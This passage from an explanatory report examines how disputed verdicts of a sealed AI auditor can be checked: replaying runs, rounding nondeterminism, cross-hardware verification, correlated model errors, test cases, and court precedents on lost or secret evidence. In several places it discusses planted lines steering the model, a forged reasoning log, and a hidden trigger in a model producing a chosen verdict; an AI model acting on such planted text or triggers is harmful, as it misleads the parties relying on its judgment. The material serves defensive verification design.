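| A full log in escrow | Until the holders destroy the key | Enough keyholders acting together |
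| Originals matched to commitments | As long as both sides keep them | A, by withholding or losing a file |

Re-running before erasure is simplest, because nobody has to hand over or unlock anything. The sealed environment could do it automatically whenever the first answer is "breach" and release a verdict only afterwards. But the environment can run only the tests that A and B thought of in advance. If somebody discovers a software flaw months later, B needs a surviving log or the originals.

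A replay also needs every input, because a language model's output depends on everything it was given. If A has lost one of 400 files, nobody can replay the run exactly, but a second model could still judge the other 399, and the tribunal could decide how much the missing file matters.

The parties also need somewhere to do the re-run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses checking a data center by re-running part of its declared work, and calls the mutually trusted computers this requires "a tall order". The obvious candidate is the sealed room where the first verdict was produced, unless B's complaint is about that room.

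### Why the same inputs can give different answers

Language models often give different answers to the same question, even when they aren't set to vary their answers, because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

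*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example. The company's engineers took eight numbers that cancel out exactly, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

Somebody who sends a model the same question twice can get different rounding because other people's traffic has changed in the meantime. A busy server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program divides up its sums. People commonly attributed these differences to the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, but Thinking Machines found that this plays no part when a model answers questions.

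The differences are tiny, but a model writes one token at a time, and sometimes two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Rounding then determines which one it writes, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's test on a model of 235 billion parameters. With random sampling switched off, 1,000 runs on the same input produced 80 different texts.

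The company fixed this with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, every run then produced the same text, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

A sealed model should run alone on its machine, so that its batch size never varies, which removes the main everyday cause of differing results. A different chip or software version may still change the result by adding numbers in a different order. The log should therefore record the type and number of chips, how they shared the work, the software versions, the batch size, the order of the files, and the seed and other sampling settings. Parties who expect appeals years later might also store a few of the same chips.

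Whole numbers would avoid the problem, since they add up to the same total in any order. Solberg's converted model uses them, but its top-ranked token sometimes differs from the original's, so it is a slightly different model.

### Checking a run on different hardware

If the original chips are gone and a replay on newer ones differs from the log in a few places, B will say that somebody tampered with the run, and A will blame rounding. Karvonen and colleagues' method tests whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding.

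It relies on how most software samples. The model gives each candidate token a score. The program adds a random number derived from the seed, multiplied by the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance matters), and writes the token with the highest total. Say the scores are 2.0 for "breach" and 1.8 for "no", and the seed supplies 0.1 and 0.4. At temperature 1, the totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so the replay picks "no". If the log says "breach", the gap is 0.1:

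gap = (score + temperature × noise) of the replay's token − (score + temperature × noise) of the logged token

The gap is zero when the two agree. A gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 5 suggests a different model, different settings or a forged text.

The tribunal can feed the logged text through the model in one pass and calculate the gap at every position, without having the model write its reasoning again. This often processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing them. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They needed at most 300 tokens to detect, almost without error, that somebody had rounded the model's weights to four bits. Detecting a subtler change, in which the model's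 cached calculations for earlier text were stored at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

A one-word verdict is far too short to check this way, so the model's reasoning must be kept as well, which is a reason to keep at least a thin log. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide the change that B fears most, a single altered word at the end. On the 30-billion-parameter model, with a mixture of chips counted as acceptable, the standard average missed a simulated fault that affected one token in a hundred, but a measure that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it. The tribunal should examine the gap for the verdict separately.

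They also tested short fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, which revealed the four-bit rounding within two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the right model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. An operator who favored A could write an argument for "breach" himself, run it through the agreed model and log valid fingerprints. The check with the seed would expose him, because the model would have chosen different words.

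Honest operators get computations wrong too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. An exact replay with the same software would reproduce a bug like that, and the outputs would match perfectly. To find such a bug, the tribunal needs separately written software and must tolerate small rounding differences.

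### Finding the first step at which two runs disagree

Suppose A and B each run the agreed model on their own computer in the sealed room and get opposite verdicts. A referee could run the model a third time, but then everyone would have to trust the referee's computer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a referee with very little computing power to settle the dispute.

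If two runs start from the same numbers and end differently, there must be a first step where they differ. To find it, each machine hashes its internal state at regular points and sends the hashes to the referee. Suppose the reasoning is 1,000 tokens long and the machines send a hash every 100 tokens. If the hashes agree at token 400 and differ at token 500, the machines redo that stretch with a hash every ten tokens. That narrows the first difference to tokens 431 to 440, and another round identifies it as token 437.

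The referee then compares the operations that produced this token, in order, until it reaches one for which both machines report the same inputs but different outputs. That operation may be a single multiplication of two tables of numbers, which the referee repeats to see which machine was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. If the reported inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the agreed starting data or to an earlier operation whose result both machines had accepted.

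Arun and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for training, though they say it extends directly to running a model. The protocol gives the right answer if at least one machine is honest. A and B are more likely than most to meet this condition because they want opposite verdicts, so one of them always has a reason to compute the correct one. But a bug in the shared software would make both machines give the same wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to search for.

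Machines that run the model correctly must also produce results that match to the last digit, since otherwise the search finds only the first rounding difference. The team therefore wrote a library that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. It roughly doubled the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 and more than tripled that of a 1-billion-parameter model on a smaller chip. Neither slowdown would matter much for one dispute. The bigger limitation is that in early 2025 the library worked only on single chips and with 32-bit numbers, while large models run across many chips at lower precision.

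The numbers that enter the disputed operation derive from A's and B's confidential records, so the referee should be a small program inside the sealed room, and only its ruling should leave.

### A replay repeats the model's mistakes

A replay that produces the same verdict refutes the complaint that somebody rigged the machine. It is useful even when the attestation certificate passes verification, because a forged certificate can't make a false verdict match what the model computes from the committed files.

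A re-run by the same model does not show that the model's judgment was correct. If the model misread a date the first time, it will misread it again, and a line that A planted will steer it again. The 9.8 false findings in the running example all come from the model itself, so replaying every breach verdict would confirm all 9.8 along with the 19 correct ones, and 34% of the verdicts would still be wrong. Cankaya and colleagues therefore leave the judgment of compliance to a separate stage.

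The tribunal can learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, it might run the model 100 times, changing only the seed. If 98 runs return "breach", the verdict depends little on the seed, although the model could still be consistently wrong. If only 55 do, the original verdict was close to chance, and B can fairly ask the tribunal to treat it as "unsure". Releasing the count would leak up to 6.7 bits, so the parties may prefer to agree on a threshold and release only whether the count passed it.

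The tribunal can also change the inputs. If leaving out one of A's files changes the verdict to "no breach", that file may contain planted text or the proof of B's guilt, so a person or another sealed program has to look at it.

Repeatable runs make such tests much easier to interpret. In Rowstron's test with the wrong papers, some of the changed answers may have come from the model that planned its questions afresh each time. If the seed and the arithmetic are fixed, the edit is the only difference between runs. A harmless edit can still change the result when two answers are nearly tied, so the tribunal should repeat the test with several seeds.

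### How much is a second model's agreement worth?

A second model can catch a misjudgment, provided it doesn't make the same one. Take the 19 correct and 9.8 false findings again, and suppose the second model confirms 95% of the correct ones, or 18.05. If it repeats a share r of the false ones, then:

share of confirmed findings that are wrong = 9.8r / (9.8r + 18.05)

| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | False findings left | Share of confirmed findings that are wrong |
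|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 14% |
| 60% | 5.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 9.3 | 34% |
| 100% | 9.8 | 35% |

The top row shows what A and B would get if the models erred independently, since a second model that flags 1% of all compliant parties would also flag 1% of those the first model wrongly flagged. If the second model repeats 95% of the false flags, the review achieves nothing. Above 95%, it does slight harm, because it dismisses a larger share of the real breaches than of the false ones.

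Nobody has published r for training logs, but researchers have measured how models fail on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

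That 60% is how often the two models agreed on questions both got wrong, so it can't be used in the formula as r, the chance that the second model is wrong given that the first one was. If the only answers are "breach" and "no breach", two wrong models always agree, whatever r is. The 60% row in the table is therefore an assumption. The exam results show only that the models' errors shouldn't be assumed to be independent.

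*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the flagships released this autumn. If the models had made errors independently, at the rates their scores imply, all 15 would have been right on about 3 questions, and there would almost certainly have been no question that all 15 missed. In fact, all 15 were right on 95 questions and wrong on 5. Much of this overlap arises because some questions are harder than others, but that still makes B a poor check, since a case that misled one model is probably a hard one.

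Of the five questions that nobody got right, one required a document that the models hadn't received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. Similarly, a second model can't help B much if the exonerating message was never among the inputs, or if the definition of a run is unclear.

Better models may not fix this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, and they report that Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. A and B would still want more accurate models because they make fewer errors overall, but a second good model is more likely to make the same errors that remain.

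Adding more models helps less than one might hope. In Manrique and colleagues' test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This is partly because the panel included weak models, but the failing models also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) described 160 questions that all 37 models in an earlier comparison got wrong. On one of those questions, every model gave the same wrong answer.

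In this invented example, adding models to a panel eventually stops helping. Suppose half of the 9.8 false findings have a cause that misleads every model, and each additional model errs 20% of the time on the other half. One additional model then repeats 60% of the errors, which leaves 24.6% of confirmed findings wrong. The share falls to 22.9% if two additional models must confirm each finding, but rises to 23.3% with three, because each extra model rejects another 5% of the real breaches and cannot catch the shared errors.

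### Who picks the second model?

If B picks the second model after losing, B can privately try dozens of open models on its own logs and nominate the most lenient. A can look for the harshest in the same way. The agreement should therefore name the second model, or a short list from which to draw it at random, before the first model runs.

An obvious rule is to take a model from another company, but that buys less independence than it seems to. Once Kim and colleagues had allowed for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their joint errors only about 2 percentage points more often in the smaller group and 7 points more in the larger. They also found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although they knew of no public link between the two. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that Claude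 Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Their measure counts correct answers too, so this partly reflects that both models were usually right.)

Rival states will probably insist on a model from each side anyway, and they have a good reason to. If a developer has hidden a trigger in its model to produce a chosen verdict, the other side's model is unlikely to respond to it.

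The second model also has to be about as good as the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down stronger models when they were right and it was wrong. A weak second model would therefore accept some false findings and reject some correct ones.

The best way to make the choice is to test the particular pair of models, but this takes many cases. If the first model wrongly flags 1% of compliant parties, A and B need about 10,000 compliant test cases to collect 100 of its errors. If the second model repeats 60 of those 100, the true repeat rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

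### What follows if the models disagree?

With r at 60%, the second model overturns 3.92 false findings and 0.95 correct ones, so about 80% of the parties in a split are innocent. If the models erred independently, that share would be 91%. Either figure seems too high to justify penalties, but at 80%, one in five of these parties did cheat, so dropping the case would be reckless. A split could suspend the penalties and trigger a new inspection.

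Asking a third model to break the tie is less attractive. It would judge only the cases on which two capable models had disagreed, and its error rate on those is likely to be much higher than 1%. The outcome for B would also depend on which model was third on the list.

It would be more useful to find out what the models disagree about. If each picks its main reason from the agreed list of 32, the sealed environment can release both choices in ten bits. If one model's main reason is the shared starting weights and the other's is the pause between the jobs, the dispute is about the definition of a run, which A and B have to settle themselves. If the models disagree about whether the second job used the first job's weights, a record may settle it.

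Review by a second model is much less useful to A when the first verdict is "compliant". The running example has about 971 such verdicts, and only one is a missed breach. Reviewing them all would at best find that breach, and would also produce 4 to 10 new false findings, depending on how many errors the models share. A should have some outside evidence before it can demand a review.

### Testing the model when no inputs remain

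If the operator has erased the inputs, nobody kept a full log, and A's originals are gone, there is nothing to re-run. The model still exists, so B can test it on constructed cases, which are invented logs where both sides agree on the right answer.

Suppose the model judges n compliant cases and makes no mistakes. By the same arithmetic as for A's random checks of B's records, the highest error rate that the tests leave plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

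p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 tests, that is 1%. One mistake in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. These tests don't measure how often breaches are missed. Measuring that would take another 300 cases in which the party did cheat.

A clean result on 300 cases does not vindicate the verdict against B. The running example already assumes an error rate of 1%, and 34% of its breach verdicts are wrong. Reducing that share to 5% requires an error rate of 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 compliant cases without a mistake.

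The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble the disputed one. B paused its training for a change of data. If only three of the 300 cases contain such a pause, a result with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 63% on cases like B's. B should therefore ask for a few hundred cases built around its own situation, starting from its own originals and inventing A's side. Suppose the model wrongly flags 40% of the compliant cases, 2% of real developers who pause in this way are in breach, and the model catches 95% of those. Then about 95% of its breach verdicts against such developers are wrong. That would be a strong argument for setting the verdict aside, even though nobody can show how the model interpreted the March records.

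B will write cases that trip the model up and A will write easy ones, so each could write half, and both could label all of them before the model runs. They will disagree about some labels, and should leave those cases out of the error rate but count them, because a large number would suggest that the rule is unclear.

Good test cases take more work than one might expect. Manrique and colleagues had experts review all 1,042 of their questions, and 971 needed editing. Even then, one question given to the models had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". If the sealed model fails a test, somebody should check the test for errors before treating the failure as evidence against the model.

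The tests must also run on the same system that judged B, and the model's name isn't enough to establish that. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies offering the same open model, Kimi K2. Some companies' versions matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure. A and B therefore each need to keep a copy of the exact weights, software and settings that the attestation certificate covers.

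B can plant lines in the test logs and see whether they change the model's verdict. If 30 out of 100 such lines do, B has shown that A could have steered the model, but it still has no evidence that A did, because constructed cases can't reveal what was in A's files.

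## What do courts do when evidence was destroyed or may not be shown?

B can learn from invented test cases how the model tends to err, but someone must still decide B's case without knowing what was in A's files. Courts have long faced similar problems when breath samples, police evidence or emails were destroyed, and when secret evidence exists but one side may not see it. Their rulings contain many of the arguments A and B would have over whom the uncertainty should count against, although most of the courts' rules wouldn't bind A and B, who will probably write their own and may have a private arbitrator apply them.

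### A breath test without the breath

The nearest precedent is *California v. Trombetta* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Police had stopped four motorists on suspicion of drunk driving and had each blow into an Intoxilyzer, which measures alcohol in breath with infrared light. All four registered well above 0.10%, the level at which state law presumed a driver drunk. The machine then flushed out the breath with clean air, as it did after every test. The drivers argued that the police should have kept a sample for retesting. Kits for storing breath existed, and a California appeals court agreed with the drivers.

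The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The officers had followed their normal practice in good faith, and the evidence at trial was the machine's reading, not the breath. The Court also held that the Constitution requires a state to preserve evidence only if the evidence's value to the defense was apparent before it was destroyed and the defendant can't reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere.

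The drivers failed both parts. The state had certified the machine, and officers took two samples whose results had to agree within 0.02. A stored sample would therefore almost always have confirmed the reading. The drivers had also identified only three ways the machine could go wrong (bad calibration, outside interference and operator error), and they could investigate each without a stored sample. They could inspect the machine and its weekly calibration results, show that they had been dieting or near a source of radio waves, and cross-examine the officer.

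This reasoning fits a sealed model less well than a breath tester, because the model interprets its inputs. A would compare the inputs to the breath and the finding of "breach by B" to the reading, and would point out that B can check the attestation and try the model on test cases, much as the drivers could check the calibration. But the model may misread one sentence in one engineer's message, and B can't show that without the sentence. The Court's test would also be nearly impossible for B to pass. Nobody reads the inputs before the operator erases them, so nobody could have noticed that one of A's files would clear B.

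The ruling also assumes that a stored sample would rarely have cleared anyone. That is plausible for drivers whom the police already suspected. In the running example of routine checks, however, 34% of breach verdicts are false, so a perfect re-examination would clear about one losing party in three. If checks take place only when a breach is as likely as not, about 1% of breach verdicts are false, and A's argument is much stronger. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that stored samples matter more when the machine is less reliable, and that readings from an error-prone machine might not be enough to convict.

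### The bad-faith rule, and the man it kept in prison

In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the lost evidence was more likely to have helped the defendant. A man had abducted and sexually assaulted a ten-year-old boy in 1983, and the boy picked Larry Youngblood out of a set of photographs. The police had refrigerated a doctor's swabs but not the boy's clothing, and later tests couldn't identify the attacker. Experts testified that prompt tests on properly stored samples might have exonerated Youngblood, but the jury convicted him.

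A state appeals court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the defendant can show that the police acted in bad faith. Bad faith depends on what the police knew about the evidence's value when they lost it. The majority didn't want courts to have to guess what lost material contained, or police to have to keep everything that might conceivably matter. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that a good-faith attempt at a fair trial does not satisfy the Constitution if the trial is unfair.

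Justice Stevens agreed with the outcome but thought the rule too broad. He noted that the trial judge had let the jurors infer that any lost evidence would have hurt the state's case. They convicted Youngblood anyway, which suggested to Stevens that the lost evidence was immaterial, but he was wrong. According to the Innocence Project's *Larry Youngblood*, new DNA tests on the degraded samples cleared Youngblood in August 2000, after he had spent nine years in prison. The DNA matched another man, who was convicted in 2002.

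Allowing the people who decide a case to draw an inference is therefore weak protection if they already believe the main evidence. The jurors believed an eyewitness, and a tribunal may believe a sealed model just as readily. Public defenders told Jin and Salehi that they had to overcome judges' and jurors' uncritical attitudes to forensic software. Youngblood was also lucky that the police had kept damaged samples that no laboratory could use when he was tried. An escrowed log might similarly become more useful as models improve.

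The bad-faith rule wouldn't help B with the agreed erasure, because the operator wipes the machine on instructions that A and B both gave before any of them knew the verdict. The rule could help only if A deleted its originals after winning, and even then B would have to prove what A knew when it deleted them.

### Lost files in a civil case

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure fits a dispute between two companies better. It covers electronic records that a party should have kept because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be restored or replaced, a court may respond in proportion to the harm. The harshest responses require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records. The court may then presume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, tell a jury that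 it may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favor, according to the rule's text as reproduced by the e-Discovery Team, a legal blog.

Applied to A's originals, the rule would work roughly like this:

| How A lost its files | What a court could do |
|---|---|
| A flood destroyed them despite reasonable precautions | Nothing under this rule |
| A's software deleted them on schedule, before anyone could expect a dispute | Nothing under this rule |
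| A carelessly left the scheduled deletion running after B appealed | Repair any harm to B's case, for example by excluding a related piece of A's evidence |
| A deleted them to stop the appeal | Presume that they would have helped B, or decide the case for B |
| Any of these, but a full copy survives elsewhere | Use the copy and take no further measures |

Some federal courts used to allow the presumption for mere carelessness. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* rejected this in the note to the 2015 version, on the grounds that someone who destroys a record to keep it out of court probably knows it is damaging, while someone who carelessly loses a record may have lost one that would have helped them.

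The note leaves courts free to draw the traditional inference against a party that has a document and doesn't produce it. The tribunal may therefore infer that the files are unfavorable to A if A admits that it has them and refuses to hand them over, but it may not if A has lost them through apparent carelessness. This gives a dishonest A an incentive to appear careless.

### What can an adverse inference mean if both sides agreed to the erasure?

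An adverse inference is the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. It is reasonable only if that party was more likely to lose damaging evidence than helpful evidence. In terms of odds:

odds that the verdict is wrong, given the loss = odds before × P(loss if the verdict is wrong) / P(loss if the verdict is right)

The agreed erasure happens whatever the files contain, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. A tribunal therefore can't learn anything about B's guilt from the deletion.

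If A's originals are lost after the verdict, the loss can be evidence that the verdict is wrong. In the running example, the odds that a breach verdict is wrong are 9.8 to 19, a 34% chance. Suppose A can tell whether its files would clear B, and that it loses 30% of files that would but only 2% of files that wouldn't, all of those by accident. After a loss, the odds become 9.8 × 0.30 to 19 × 0.02, or 2.94 to 0.38, and the chance that the verdict is wrong rises to 89%. If A instead loses 2% of its files in either case, the chance stays at 34%.

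A and B won't know these percentages, so they may prefer a fixed penalty, such as Cankaya's rule that missing data count as a failed check. That is a contract term rather than an inference, and it can be fair even when the loss was accidental, because both sides accepted the duty to keep their files. The tribunal should then say that A failed to keep its files, and avoid claiming to know what was in them. (Iraq, which secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991, had great trouble convincing inspectors that the weapons were gone.)

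The timing of the erasure can also matter in law. Under the common-law duty behind Rule 37(e), a party must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A verdict of "breach" makes a lawsuit very foreseeable, so if the operator learns the verdict on Monday and wipes the machine on Tuesday, B could argue that the wipe destroyed evidence that should have been preserved. The U.S. Courts' note treats a system's routine operation as relevant to whether a party behaved reasonably, but adds that a party may have to interrupt that routine.

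B's signature on the erasure agreement would be a strong reply, at least to B. The environment could also wipe the inputs before releasing the verdict. That would give A and B a cleaner legal position, but it would leave no time for the automatic appeals that a delayed erasure allows.

### When a court orders a party not to delete

A promise to delete data doesn't bind a third party who wants the data as evidence. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and feared that deleted conversations contained evidence. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, many of whom had deleted their chats expecting the company to erase them soon. A district judge rejected the objection in June.

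OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the magistrate judge approved in October. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

OpenAI's business customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because the company didn't store their conversations. Similarly, with a sealed model, a court would find it hard to preserve records that exist for an hour in a machine's memory, but it could easily preserve an escrowed log that the parties plan to keep for 90 days. The person asking for the order might be a shareholder of B or an author who suspects that A trained on her books, and neither would have agreed to any erasure.

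A and B can't rule this out by contract. They can agree that whoever receives such an order will tell the other side at once, that the log will stay encrypted while they contest the order, and that they will ask the court to let a sealed program search the log instead of making them hand over the key. They could also record less in the log, so that it contains less worth asking for.

### The least a person must be told

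When evidence exists but is too sensitive to disclose, some courts have set a minimum that the excluded party must be told. The leading case is *A and Others v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2009. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Britain had detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. A special commission reviewed the detentions, partly on evidence kept secret from the detainees and their lawyers.

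Each detainee had a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who could read the secret evidence and challenge it on the detainee's behalf. But once she had read it, she generally couldn't discuss the case with him. The court accepted that a special advocate could provide valuable help, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give her useful instructions beforehand. For example, a detainee accused of being at a named training camp between certain dates could offer an alibi without seeing the source of the allegation.

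Four of the detainees hadn't received enough information. Two of them knew the government accused them of raising money for terrorists. They had seen some evidence about the money, but not the evidence that supposedly connected it to terrorism, which was the part they needed to answer.

Britain's highest court applied the same minimum in June 2009, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No 3)*. AF was under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts because the government suspected him of involvement in terrorism. The judges held that he had to be told enough about the allegations to answer them, however strong the secret case was. The main opposing argument was that disclosure is pointless when the secret evidence is overwhelming. Lord Phillips replied that a court often can't be sure of that, because suspicion may rest on misinterpreted facts that the suspect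 could explain. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court's ruling was wrong but felt bound to follow it. The government then revoked AF's order rather than tell him more.

Courts do not require the minimum in every case. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court declined to extend it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A company facing a fine or a cap on its training runs probably has a weaker claim to the minimum than someone in detention, but A and B can agree to adopt it.

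"Breach by B" falls far short of it. B is in the position of the detainees who knew about the money but not the connection, or a worse one, because B doesn't know which job the model objected to. A useful allegation would be "job 3,107 continued job 2,954", which need not take many bits. If B's log lists 5,000 jobs, naming one takes about 12.3 bits and naming a pair about 24.6. Five more bits for the main reason and two for the verdict bring the total to about 32. The environment could release this to B alone. Since it names only B's own jobs, it would tell B little about A's records unless somebody had rigged the model to encode them.

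The sealed environment could also test whether the verdict depends on evidence B can't see. Before the erasure, it could run the model again without A's files and release one more bit showing whether the answer changed. If it did, the secret evidence was decisive, and the agreement could require more disclosure or a milder penalty.

### Secret evidence in EU courts

The EU's Court of Justice took a somewhat different approach in 2013, in the second case brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU had frozen his funds because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The court held that the EU authorities had to show that at least one of their reasons was well founded, and that Kadi didn't have to prove his innocence. The authorities could ask the court to keep evidence from Kadi, but they couldn't rely on evidence they withheld from the court. Most of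 the reasons were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he answered them in detail. He won because nobody produced evidence to support them.

The Kadi rule puts the burden of proof on the accuser, whereas the appeal procedure in *Auditor in a box* leaves it largely with the flagged party. The Kadi rule would suit B best when A alleges a secret training run, because B can rarely disprove such a claim.

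In February 2025, the same court applied similar reasoning to trade secrets in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her credit. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a copy of the algorithm would not. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

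This kind of explanation would suit a sealed verdict. The environment could change a few of B's facts and report, for example, that the verdict would have been "no breach" if the second job had started from random weights. B could then check how the job started. But the model has to run these variations before the inputs are destroyed.

| Arrangement | Who can see the secret evidence | What the excluded party receives |
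|---|---|---|
| UK special advocate | The judge and the advocate | Enough detail to answer the allegations |
| Second Kadi ruling | The EU court | A summary of reasons that someone must be able to support |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The court or data protection authority | An explanation, limited where trade secrets outweigh it |
| Sealed verdict after full erasure | Nobody | The verdict |

Each of the first three arrangements works because a neutral person can still examine the evidence that the excluded party can't see. Once the AI's inputs have been erased, neither a special advocate nor a judge can examine them.

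A and B could fix this by using a second sealed model as B's special advocate. A human advocate who read A's logs during the run wouldn't work, because she would remember them. B would give the second model written instructions beforehand, it would argue B's side against the first model's draft finding, and the wipe would erase both models' memory of the case. No court has tested such an arrangement, and the second model might miss the same things as the first.

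### When a score can't be checked

A case from Houston is closer to an AI verdict because a secret program judged people. The city's school district rated teachers partly on a statistical score of how much their students' test results improved, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers' expert got limited access under a court order but couldn't reproduce the scores, and the district didn't check them.

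In May 2017, a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process. The scores might have been wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and the teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct just one score, because a new analysis might change everyone else's. The judge didn't think SAS should have to reveal its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public body makes such serious decisions with a secret method that people can't challenge, the right remedy is to overturn the policy.

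The case settled later that year without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't check. The ruling concerned a public employer's constitutional duties, so it wouldn't bind two private companies. Its remedy would still appeal to B, because A would keep its secrets but couldn't use the verdict to impose a penalty.

*Trombetta* and the Houston ruling are more consistent than they seem. The drivers could inspect the machine, its calibration data and the officer's procedure, while the teachers could inspect almost nothing that would reveal an error. B is somewhere in between, because it can examine the model and the prompt closely but can't see half of the evidence.

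### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

If A went to a US federal court to enforce a penalty, B would probably object that the AI's verdict was unreliable evidence. Federal rules require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. The rules are less clear about AI output offered without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

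A proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee responsible, and his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) contains a new draft. Whoever offers the AI's output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on a reliable method reliably applied to the case. They would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

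The draft explanatory note would have judges consider which records the system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The lack of surviving inputs would count against a sealed verdict, but less so if A could produce an attestation certificate, a thin log and thousands of relevant test cases. The note would also have judges consider whether the system has passed tests in similar circumstances. B would want to know this about training runs that pause for a change of data.

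B might still struggle to persuade a jury. Furman points out that nobody can cross-examine a machine, and the draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume an output is reliable just because a machine produced it. The committee thinks the rule against secondhand statements (hearsay) probably doesn't apply, because the usual cure for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with a machine. Bellin's title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, suggests that he would start from that rule.

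The draft isn't law and may never be. The original version was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee rewrote it in May but didn't release the new text for comment. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At hearings on October 15, experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November 3, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

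### Who should bear the doubt?

If nobody can re-examine the verdict, A and B need a default. The verdict can stand, it can lapse, or it can justify only limited measures, such as extra inspections or a temporary cap on new training runs. Each option has some legal support. In *Trombetta*, the court let the machine's reading stand. The British government dropped AF's control order rather than disclose more. Rule 37(e) lets courts respond to the careless loss of evidence only as far as needed to cure the harm.

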